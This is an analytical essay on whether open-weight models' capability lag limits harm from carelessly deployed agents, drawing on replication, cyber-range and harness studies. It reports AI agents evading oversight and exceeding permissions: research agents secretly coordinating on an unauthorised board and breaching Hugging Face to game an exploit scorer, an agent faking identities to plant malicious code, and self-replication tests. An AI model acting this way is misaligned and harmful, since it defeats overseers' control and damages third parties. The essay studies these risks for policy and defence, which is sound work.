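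Cuadron and Gupta's results for chains of requests roughly match this calculation. The ten models completed about 95% of individual requests, which predicts that they would finish about 36% of chains (0.95^20) without a mistake. They finished 39% without one. An agent that had made a mistake without noticing was about twice as likely to fail the next request. When Cuadron and Gupta responded to each failed request by telling the agent only that verification had failed and letting it make one repair, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failed test once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed.

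Reckless owners seldom provide such a message, so their cheap agents perform more like the top row of the table.

With enough checking, small models can complete very long jobs. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A new agent handled each move and saw only the current position, the previous move and the overall strategy. The system kept sampling answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often came from faulty reasoning.

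If the right answer has probability p and competes with one wrong answer, a lead of v votes selects the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v)

For a model that makes one error in 1,000 moves, requiring a three-vote lead cuts the error rate to about one in a billion. This raises the chance of completing a million moves from practically zero to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, would have cost even less.

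The puzzle is unusually well suited to this method because the strategy is known and every move looks much like the last. The method requires that someone divide the job into small steps in advance, that the right answer be more likely than any particular wrong one, and that errors rarely coincide. Tasks like running a business or breaking into an unfamiliar network rarely come with the steps laid out, and working them out is often the hardest part.

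Retrying also doesn't help if a chain of steps includes one the model can't do. In the 2024 tests, the small Pythia models solved none of a set of competition programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. If GLM-5.2 stalled on AISI's simulated network because it lacked a particular skill, running a thousand copies would not complete the attack.

### Better harnesses

An owner could also try to close the gap with a better harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that the harness matters more than the choice among leading models. On a standard set of software faults, it cites differences of 11 to 15 points between harnesses running the same model. On a harder set, six leading models in one harness were only 4.9 points apart.

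In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) doubt many such figures because most come from a single run. They ran seven models in three harnesses and then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed about 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness. Some of the earlier differences may also reflect poor installation. In one study they cite, a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

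On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36 to 38 faults in every harness. Six cheaper models, including ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, fixed between 10 and 27. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved the most when it switched harnesses, fixing 20 or 21 faults in a minimal one and 27 in OpenCode, which is full-featured. That narrowed its gap with Opus from about 16 tasks to 11. The same switch made one Qwen model worse on the easier tasks.

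*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) found larger effects among ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. Elaborate harnesses helped the weaker models most with routine repairs, but only the stronger models could use them well on open-ended work, such as writing a whole program. Adding better tools and specialised helper agents to a minimal harness raised DeepSeek V4-Pro's score on open-ended work by 6.2 points. Adding general-purpose helpers or automatically shortening the agent's history sometimes made the results worse.

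On everyday tasks the gap is already small. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash scored 69.0 on general tasks in OpenClaw, against 73.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading closed model. Kimi K3 ranged from 60.0 to 69.5 depending on the harness, so an unsuitable harness can lower a model's score by more than the 4.1 points between GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. A harness therefore seems to determine how much of a model's ability its owner can use, and seldom adds much to that ability.

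### Agents working as a team

Agents can also divide up a job, and large teams of strong models have done remarkable work this way. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) notes that many agents working together produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which answered a famous problem about fluid flow. But it also cites a study of 260 set-ups in which coordination made agents less accurate on tasks whose steps must be done in order.

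In their own experiments, each of several users had a separate agent, and the agents had to share something scarce. In one, 4 to 16 researchers had to divide an overnight computing budget that was too small for everyone. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent acting for all the researchers achieved 64%. As teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents grew from four members to sixteen, the share that took any action fell from 82% to 25%.

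In another experiment, agents arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the team. Team members often placed the order before reading a message about the request. A rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed cases with Claude Opus 5 and 62% with Claude Sonnet 5.

A thousand hobbyists' agents are more like these teams than one organised workforce. They serve different people and nobody coordinates them, so their abilities don't automatically add up. They can still interfere with each other and cause accidents.

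Teams whose members share a goal can be less careful than a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a cost limit, and no program could meet both. They compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all using the same model.

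With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and one point with Sonnet 4.6. But the gap did not always grow with capability. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent did its own part, but fewer of the teams tested the finished program on real data, and those that found a problem were less likely to fix it. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. A careful owner could set this up with a few sentences of instructions, but an owner who starts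 nine agents and leaves would get a team without these safeguards.

Both studies used mostly or only closed models, so they provide little evidence about how well open-weight agents cooperate. Their results do suggest that making a team bigger does not remove the need for someone to take responsibility.

### Breadth and depth

Some harms, such as mass fraud, require many separate attempts but only moderate skill in each. If one message in 10,000 finds a victim, a million messages find about a hundred. The fraudster doesn't care which people reply, and a payment shows that an attempt has worked. If a frontier model's messages were twice as persuasive, a cheaper model could find as many victims by sending twice as many messages.

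Cost would hardly be an obstacle, since a hundred agents that each used 1.2 million tokens a day would cost less than $2 a day at AISI's price for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Spam filters are a bigger obstacle. A filter that recognises one message can block thousands of similar ones, so the attempts fail together.

Owners can cause breadth harms through carelessness. One agent that attacks a volunteer in a blog post is a nuisance, but ten thousand agents could overwhelm volunteer projects with poor code. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort blames a flood of false reports for the end of a scheme that paid people to report security flaws in curl, a widely used download tool.

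Fort, who writes for a company that sells AI security tools, also makes the best-known case for breadth in defence, arguing that "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere" will find more flaws than one brilliant detective. Eight small, cheap models all recognised a serious flaw that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, but Fort's team had already picked out the relevant code for them. When the team showed six models the repaired code three times each, five reported the flaw at least once even though it had been fixed, and three reported it every time. Cheap models produce many false alarms, and someone capable has to sort through them.

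Depth harms require a long series of steps that depend on one another, at least one of which is difficult. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, which replies to Fort's argument among others, compares finding a flaw to noticing a weakness in a padlock, and building an attack to making the pick that opens it. Depth harms include a covert break-in at a well-defended company and an agent keeping itself running while people try to shut it down. The Mythos 5 agent that invented identities to get malicious code into a public project was attempting something of this kind.

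Depth harms also tend to punish failed attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time and each failure has a 20% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2)

or about 21%, however many agents are available. Without the risk of detection, 44 independent attempts would have given 90%.

The capability lag does little to limit spam, fraud and the accumulated damage of small accidents, because a large number of cheap agents can make up for their lower capability. It limits difficult, sustained attacks much more, but only if the cheap models lack a necessary skill and the attacker cannot practise on a private copy of the target, where failed attempts would alert nobody.

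Mixed teams weaken this limit. An owner can have cheap open-weight agents do the searching and routine work, and send only the hard step to a closed frontier model. Its provider then sees only a small part of the job, which may look harmless by itself. Srinivasan and colleagues cite research in which attackers combined two safe models to carry out harmful tasks that neither could do reliably alone.

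## Have open-weight models reached the level at which careless autonomy is dangerous?

Open-weight models have reached this level for attacks on small computer networks. The best ones can break into a simulated company network from start to finish without human help, even one with basic defences, although most of their attempts fail. They have so far failed against a well-secured network that the best closed models now break into reliably. It is much less clear whether an open-weight agent could earn enough money to cover its running costs, copy itself and survive attempts to shut it down, because the best-known tests of those abilities used older models.

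### A constant lag only postpones a crossing

Let T_closed be the date when a closed model first reaches some fixed level of ability, and let L be the lag. Open-weight models reach the same level at

T_open = T_closed + L

The central weakness of the buffer argument is that a constant lag behind a rising frontier keeps reckless agents below a fixed level of capability only for a while, even if they always remain weaker than the best agents. An agent that can shut down a hospital's computers endangers patients even if a newer closed model could do more harm.

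The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Kimi K3 also completed it in July, and Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights by 27 July. On this test, T_closed is therefore April, T_open is late July, and L is between three and four months.

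Whether open-weight models have reached the dangerous level depends on how one defines it. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*), while Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten. K3 therefore reached the level in July if a single success is enough, but not if a model must succeed more than half the time.

For careless use, the level that matters is the one at which an agent could do serious harm that is hard to stop. Breaking into other people's systems could be enough by itself. An agent that nobody can switch off would also have to work for a long time without help, obtain money and computing power, and copy itself and stay online. Such an agent becomes possible only when the last of these abilities arrives:

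T_runaway = the latest of (T_closed + L), calculated separately for each ability

A developer can try to lengthen the lag for one ability, as Moonshot did by filtering hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. An owner can in effect shorten the lag by giving an agent something it could not have obtained on its own, such as a bank account.

### Working for a long time without help

METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measures this ability by how long tasks take people. It pays skilled workers to complete tasks in software, machine learning and security, and times them. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

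P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Task length is measured by how long a person would take, and agents usually finish several times faster, so a twelve-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run for twelve hours.

When METR updated its list in May 2026, the newest open-weight model on it was Kimi K2 Thinking, added the previous November. The evidence for later models is indirect. Mozilla puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about twelve hours. If open-weight models lag by 4.4 months, as Mozilla estimates, they would have reached twelve hours in June. If their horizon has since doubled every 5.5 months, the slower of Mozilla's two rates, it would have passed 16 hours around the end of August.

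METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, few of which are that long. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, only 31 took a person eight hours or more. The best-known test of this ability may therefore no longer measure open-weight models reliably. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

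A model can become capable of a harmful twelve-hour project long before anyone can safely leave it alone with a useful one, because a 50% chance of success can be enough to make a model dangerous but is too low for safe unsupervised work. Suppose a model completes 50% of twelve-hour tasks and 80% of tasks a fifth as long. The formula then gives it a 99% chance of success only on tasks that take a person about three and a half minutes or less. METR does not publish 99% horizons, which would require many more very short tasks, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it is clearly far below twelve hours.

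Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the quality of the whole result. An agent that runs for weeks must also keep track of a long history. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 89%, according to Mozilla. The gap was much smaller on ordinary command-line work, where Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8.

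The best open-weight models can probably complete many self-contained projects that would take a skilled person a full working day. No one has measured whether they can manage an open-ended project for weeks.

### Getting money and computing power

An agent needs hardly any skill to spend money that a careless owner gives it, but earning money is harder. GDPval-AA, a test in which graders compare pieces of professional work, offers a rough guide to whether an agent could do so. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 on this test by 92 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. With a gap of that size, graders should prefer K3's work to Fable's about 37% of the time. An open-weight agent could therefore produce some work that customers would pay for, but the test doesn't measure whether it could find customers, collect payment or handle complaints.

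How much an agent must earn depends on how it runs. An agent on somebody else's service might use 50 cents' worth of tokens a day, but the host can cut it off. To be independent, it needs its own machine. If data-centre chips rent for $3 an hour each, the eight-chip server that AMD used for Kimi K3 would cost $576 a day, or about $17,000 a month, although several copies of the agent could share it. If a home graphics card rents for 40 cents an hour, a 27-billion-parameter model could run for less than $10 a day. The weaker models, which lag by ten months to a year, could therefore pay for themselves most easily.

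An agent could pay the larger bill through crime, but it would have to receive and spend the money without revealing itself. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI, 2025), the most detailed public test of these skills, found that the closed models of early 2025 could rent cloud servers but struggled with identity checks. A careless owner often removes that obstacle. The OpenClaw owner who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for an agent had already passed the checks on its behalf.

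Open-weight agents can therefore already misuse the resources their owners give them. No one has measured whether such an agent could support itself starting with nothing, but this matters less when a careless owner gives it a funded account, because it then needs no income for months.

### Copying itself and staying online

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes how a runaway agent might spread. Someone first has to release, leak or steal a capable model. Agents running on it then earn money, for example through email scams, and use the money to rent or buy computing power for more copies. They hide those copies among many machines so that the authorities cannot easily find them all. METR found no decisive barrier to this growth once models are capable enough, but it reasoned through the scenario without testing whether any model could carry it out.

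*RepliBench* separately tested the parts of replication, which are obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing the model on new machines and keeping it running there. Black and colleagues gave five closed models 20 groups of tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups. On the hardest version of each group, it did so in nine. The models could write programs that spread themselves and could copy weights protected by simple security, but they had trouble setting up copies that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating by itself.

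By the formula above, open-weight models should have reached the same level some time ago. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so even with a lag of a year, open-weight models would have matched its abilities by February 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that two of them succeeded on more than 60% of its replication tests, though AISI still thought real attempts were unlikely to succeed. If the usual lag applies to replication, the best open-weight models could have matched those two by the middle of 2026. This is an inference, because AISI's published tests of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro cover cyberattacks rather than replication.

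Older tests did use open-weight models, but on a much easier task. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that agents running on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B started a separate working copy of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. In a 2025 follow-up, 11 of 32 models did so, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. The agents had access to their own weights, and nothing was in place to stop them. Copying files and starting a program is routine work for a system administrator, so these results show little about whether an agent could keep running after somebody noticed it.

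Open weights make replication easier because the agent doesn't have to steal its own weights. It can rent a machine and download its model from a public site, which looks like what thousands of legitimate users do every day. At 100 megabits a second, a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 13.5 gigabytes downloads in 18 minutes.

An agent that uses a hosted model needs to copy only its harness, its notes and the key that gives it access to the host. Its copies are easy to start, but the host can stop them all by cancelling the key. Supervision by hosts therefore matters most while agents can copy themselves but cannot yet pay for large servers of their own.

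### Breaking into networks

The best evidence is on network attacks, because governments test models for this ability directly. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. K3 completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

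K3 did worse on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in Chrome's software. It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the American models achieved it on 20 on average. The American models ran without their providers' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have used all of this ability.

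By December an open-weight model had done much better on harder ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. Both models used the same harness and standard security tools, with no internet connection. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it. Faisal (2026) gives the results in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

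| Range | Defences and starting point | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Antivirus on every machine, weak login methods disabled, signed network traffic; the model starts inside | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| Doing Life Advanced | Patched machines and accounts with reduced privileges; the model starts outside, facing one deliberately vulnerable website | 1 of 10 attempts | None; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
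| Zero Energy | Stronger controls, no planted route and no known way in | 0 of 12 attempts | 0 of 12 attempts |

One extra success in ten attempts could easily be luck, so the results support "comparable" but not "better". Twelve failures also don't prove that a model can never succeed, since a model that solves Zero Energy one time in twenty would still fail twelve times in a row more often than not. But neither model put together a complete attack on it, which suggests that they were not close.

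A successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, one success would cost about $140 on Doing Life and about $420 on Doing Life Advanced, including the failed attempts.

In July AISI cautioned that its lag figure of four to seven months could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. K3.1 Pro has now repeated them, at least on these ranges. It came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights were published nearly five months after. Moonshot's filtering may have slowed its progress, but it still reached the level of the best closed models of June.

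More capable models already exist. AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards off, solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a mistake in the set-up had given the model a head start.

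AISI published this result on 1 December 2026, so T_closed is no later than that. With a lag of four and a half months, open-weight models would have the ability by mid-April 2027, and with a lag of seven months, by the beginning of July. Faisal reports that AISI also expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027. One company's models jumped from no successes to complete success, and the next open-weight release could do the same, which is a reason not to read much into K3.1 Pro's twelve failures.

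Faster progress also means that a constant lag leaves open-weight models further behind in capability. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI's estimate of the time models take to double the length of cyber task they can complete fell from eight months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026. With a lag of four and a half months, frontier agents can complete tasks about 1.5 times as long as open-weight agents can at the older rate, and about 1.9 times as long at the newer rate. The capability gap has therefore widened, even as open-weight models have passed one fixed level after another.

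### Attacks on real software

AISI's networks are simulated, but *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI on real software, the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users. Firefox's developers publish the code of security fixes before the finished update reaches users. The experiment tested whether GLM-5.3 could use those fixes to attack people who did not have the update yet.

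It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks would have let an attacker read files on the computer of anyone who visited a prepared web page. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. No provider's safeguards intervened. The latest attacks relied on a previously unknown flaw, which Ament and colleagues reported and Firefox's developers fixed in the 27 October release. Similar attempts against Chrome failed, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on them.

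The experiment also adds to the evidence on long unaided work. GLM-5.3 spent many hours on a single difficult problem, diagnosing crashes and abandoning approaches that did not work. In July Kimi K3 had not managed to run its own code through any of the Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. That test differs too much from the Firefox one for a direct comparison, but the Firefox result is still striking for a model released only a month after K3.

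Epoch's Firefox result is less relevant to carelessness. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the research, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, before it could attack each Firefox version for $1,000. A careless owner does no such preparation, and an agent sorting email has no reason to attack its owner's browser. The result matters mainly for people who want to do harm. It also matters for careless owners as potential victims, because an agent that browses the web all day may visit a page containing such an attack.

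### Do the tests exaggerate the danger?

Test networks lack much of what protects real ones. AISI's had no security staff to monitor them or respond to intrusions, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that needs ten attempts to break in might not get a second one against a company that notices the first. AISI had also planted a route through both Doing Life ranges, and the networks had no cloud services, which many real companies use.

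Experience since the spring gives sceptics some support. Epoch AI reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. But OpenAI could monitor and block GPT-5.5's users, and nobody can monitor or block people who run K3.1 Pro on their own machines. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights only in November, so the absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence that they are safe.

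The results may also not carry over to careless owners, because the testers told the models to attack, and a hobbyist's agent normally has no such instruction. For harm to occur, that agent would also have to decide to break in as a way of finishing some other task, as OpenAI's agent did in the Medicare case.

This behavior can matter even if it is very rare. Suppose half a million agents are running and each has a one-in-100,000 chance per month of trying to break into a company's network. They would make about five attempts a month. If 10% to 30% of attempts succeeded, there would be roughly one successful break-in every month or two. The range tests give an idea of the success rate, but not of how often an agent would try.

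The tests may also understate the danger. On the earlier ranges, models were still making progress when they reached the 100-million-token limit, so a higher limit would have produced more successes. People who have the weights can also spend years getting more out of them than AISI tried to, with better harnesses and further training. The abilities AISI measures at release are therefore a minimum for what the same model can do later.

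A real attacker, or an agent that has gone astray, can also choose its target. Many small organisations are less well defended than Doing Life, which has antivirus on every machine and weak logins disabled. The tests probably overstate the danger to a bank with a full-time security team and understate it for a dental practice whose software nobody has updated in two years. An agent is also more likely to break into the dental practice by accident.

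### Which levels open-weight models have crossed

| Ability | Position in December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Day-long, well-defined computer tasks | Probably crossed, at about 50% reliability | Estimated from trends |
| Open-ended work lasting weeks | Unmeasured | METR's tests are unreliable above 16 hours |
| Misusing money and accounts an owner provides | Crossed | Needs little skill |
| Earning enough to pay for its own servers | Unmeasured | Only indirect tests of paid work |
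| Starting a copy on an unguarded machine | Crossed in 2024 | Direct tests |
| Keeping copies running while people try to stop them | Unmeasured | Closed models struggled even to keep copies running in early 2025 |
| Attacking a small, weakly defended network | Crossed in July 2026 | One success in ten |
| Attacking a small network with basic defences | Crossed with Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three successes in ten, with the model starting inside |
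| Attacking a well-secured network | Not crossed | No successes in twelve |
| Attacking current browsers | Crossed for Firefox, not for Chrome | Epoch's tests of GLM-5.3 |

A careless owner's agent could therefore already do serious damage to a poorly protected organisation if it attempted an attack. An agent that nobody can switch off would need the three abilities that remain unmeasured. Such an agent becomes possible only when the last ability it needs is in place, so progress in hacking alone cannot show whether it is possible yet. AISI could quickly reduce this uncertainty by giving its existing replication tests to K3.1 Pro, which it has already run on its networks.

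## What does a delay of a few months buy?

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by about four to seven months. That is long enough for a competent security team to fix the worst flaws it knows about, but too short to pass most legislation or to help the many organisations without a security team. The lag should also give defenders better models than the ones careless agents use. In the best-documented attack of 2026, however, the leading commercial models refused to help the defender.

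### The adaptation buffer

Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the most capable systems of the day from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice attack a power grid. The most capable systems need huge computing clusters, so governments can keep track of them. But once one company has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under scrutiny. Stopping an ability from ever spreading would take controls that became more invasive and less effective over time.

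Toner would therefore plan for the ability to spread and use the time before it does. The adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly see that an ability is coming, and ends when it is widely available. Let K be the date when defenders know what is coming, T_open the date when an open-weight model has the ability, and A the adaptation time. The time to spare is

T_open − K − A

If defenders learn of an ability only when a closed model demonstrates it, T_open − K equals the lag, and a lag shorter than A leaves them unprepared. An early forecast makes the buffer longer than the lag. Toner's example is OpenAI's statement, in the safety documentation for its Deep Research agent, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Defenders could start preparing before any model was able to give that help.

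The buffer can also end early. Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking.

Much of the preparation needs no AI. Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats such work as a complement to changing what models can do, and groups it into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. To limit the harm from careless agents, a bank could ask the owner to confirm unusual payments, a software project could require human review of new code, and anyone could keep backups, which restore deleted files no matter how capable the agent that deleted them was.

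Toner's argument covers deliberate misuse and explicitly leaves out loss of control. People have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of machines more capable than themselves. Reckless deployment can lead to either kind of problem. An agent might leak its owner's passwords, which is a familiar kind of accident, or it might resist being shut down, in which case Toner has much less confidence in adaptation.

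### Patches and rules

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and health trusts in England. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited 59 days earlier. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and that about 8% were still unfixed after a year.

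A lag of four to seven months falls between those two points. By then, most organisations that patch at all would have done so, and a longer lag would mainly help the slowest. But Verizon's figures predate agents that can write fixes. They also start from the day a fix becomes available, so they leave out the time needed to find the flaws that a model's new hacking ability exposes, and to write and test the fixes.

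New rules take longer than a few months. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The American draft rule on identity checks for cloud customers was still not binding almost two years after publication. Governments can move much faster with powers they already have. For example, the Commerce Department cut off Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, which worked because Anthropic could switch the model off.

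Governments can also set up new bodies without waiting for a law. On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks AI-assisted reports of software flaws, ranks them and passes them to government and infrastructure defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone repairs the flaws.

Thirteen days after the announcement, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which could complete the same simulated attack on a company as Claude Mythos Preview. The lag had given people just enough time to open a clearinghouse, but not enough to find out whether it worked.

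### Spotting a new kind of failure

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows how long even a well-equipped company can take to understand what its agents are doing. OpenAI was training research models inside sandboxes, sealed-off virtual computers in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service, which gradually became an unauthorised message board. By 26 May an agent had also reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed both late that month.

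On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the test. In early July, heavy use by the agents crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted its tests. The leaders handling the problem did not know the board existed.

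The agents had a new board running by 8 July. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that investigated at OpenAI's request, counted 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents already had a way to produce the answers. They broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass the answers off as honestly earned. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the attack gained them nothing.

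From 11 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents.

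| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face detects and discloses the intrusion | 5 days at most |
| OpenAI traces the intrusion to its own agents | 9 days |
| OpenAI goes from first seeing unauthorised internet access to understanding the danger | About 8 weeks |
| Organisations fix half of the critical flaws under attack | About 8 weeks after a fix exists |
| Organisations fix 92% of them | About a year after a fix exists |
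| The EU turns a proposed AI law into one in force | More than 3 years |

Some of these steps have to happen in sequence. Recognising a problem takes eight weeks and installing half of the fixes takes eight more, which uses up almost all of a four-month lag even without counting the time needed to write the fixes.

Detection may get faster. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But no security team monitors a hobbyist's agent, so its victims will often be the first to notice a problem.

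### Do defenders have the better models?

If the lag limits the strength of careless agents, its value depends on defenders having and using better models than those agents. Toner has heard people argue that a defender with GPT-6 could handle attacks by GPT-5, and thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. For example, a bank could use the best closed model to find and fix flaws in its software before a weaker open-weight model can find them. AISI describes the lag as a window for defenders with access to the most capable closed systems.

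The attackers who breached Hugging Face had a better model than its defenders. They ran mainly on an unreleased OpenAI model with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, and first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the filters could not tell an incident responder from an attacker.

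The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which had come out a month earlier, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. CAISI rated the model significantly less capable at cyber work than the strongest closed American models, but it was good enough to reconstruct the attack. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems. Reading a log takes less skill than breaking into a network, so a defender may not need the stronger model. But nobody ran a controlled comparison, and Commey points out that we don't know how much GLM-5.2 contributed.

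People drew different lessons from this. Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, and said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the filters had "actually impaired defensive security" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that open models are the fastest way to give everyone the same defences, though the company's business depends on them.

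The case complicates the buffer argument because the short lag helped the defender. If open-weight models had trailed closed ones by a year, Hugging Face would have had to analyse the attack with a model about as capable as the best closed model of mid-2025.

OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted organisations its frontier models without the restrictive filters, according to The Record. Such programmes could give defenders the advantage the lag is supposed to provide, but only if defenders enrol before an attack. Even then, a government order can remove the model, as happened with Fable 5.

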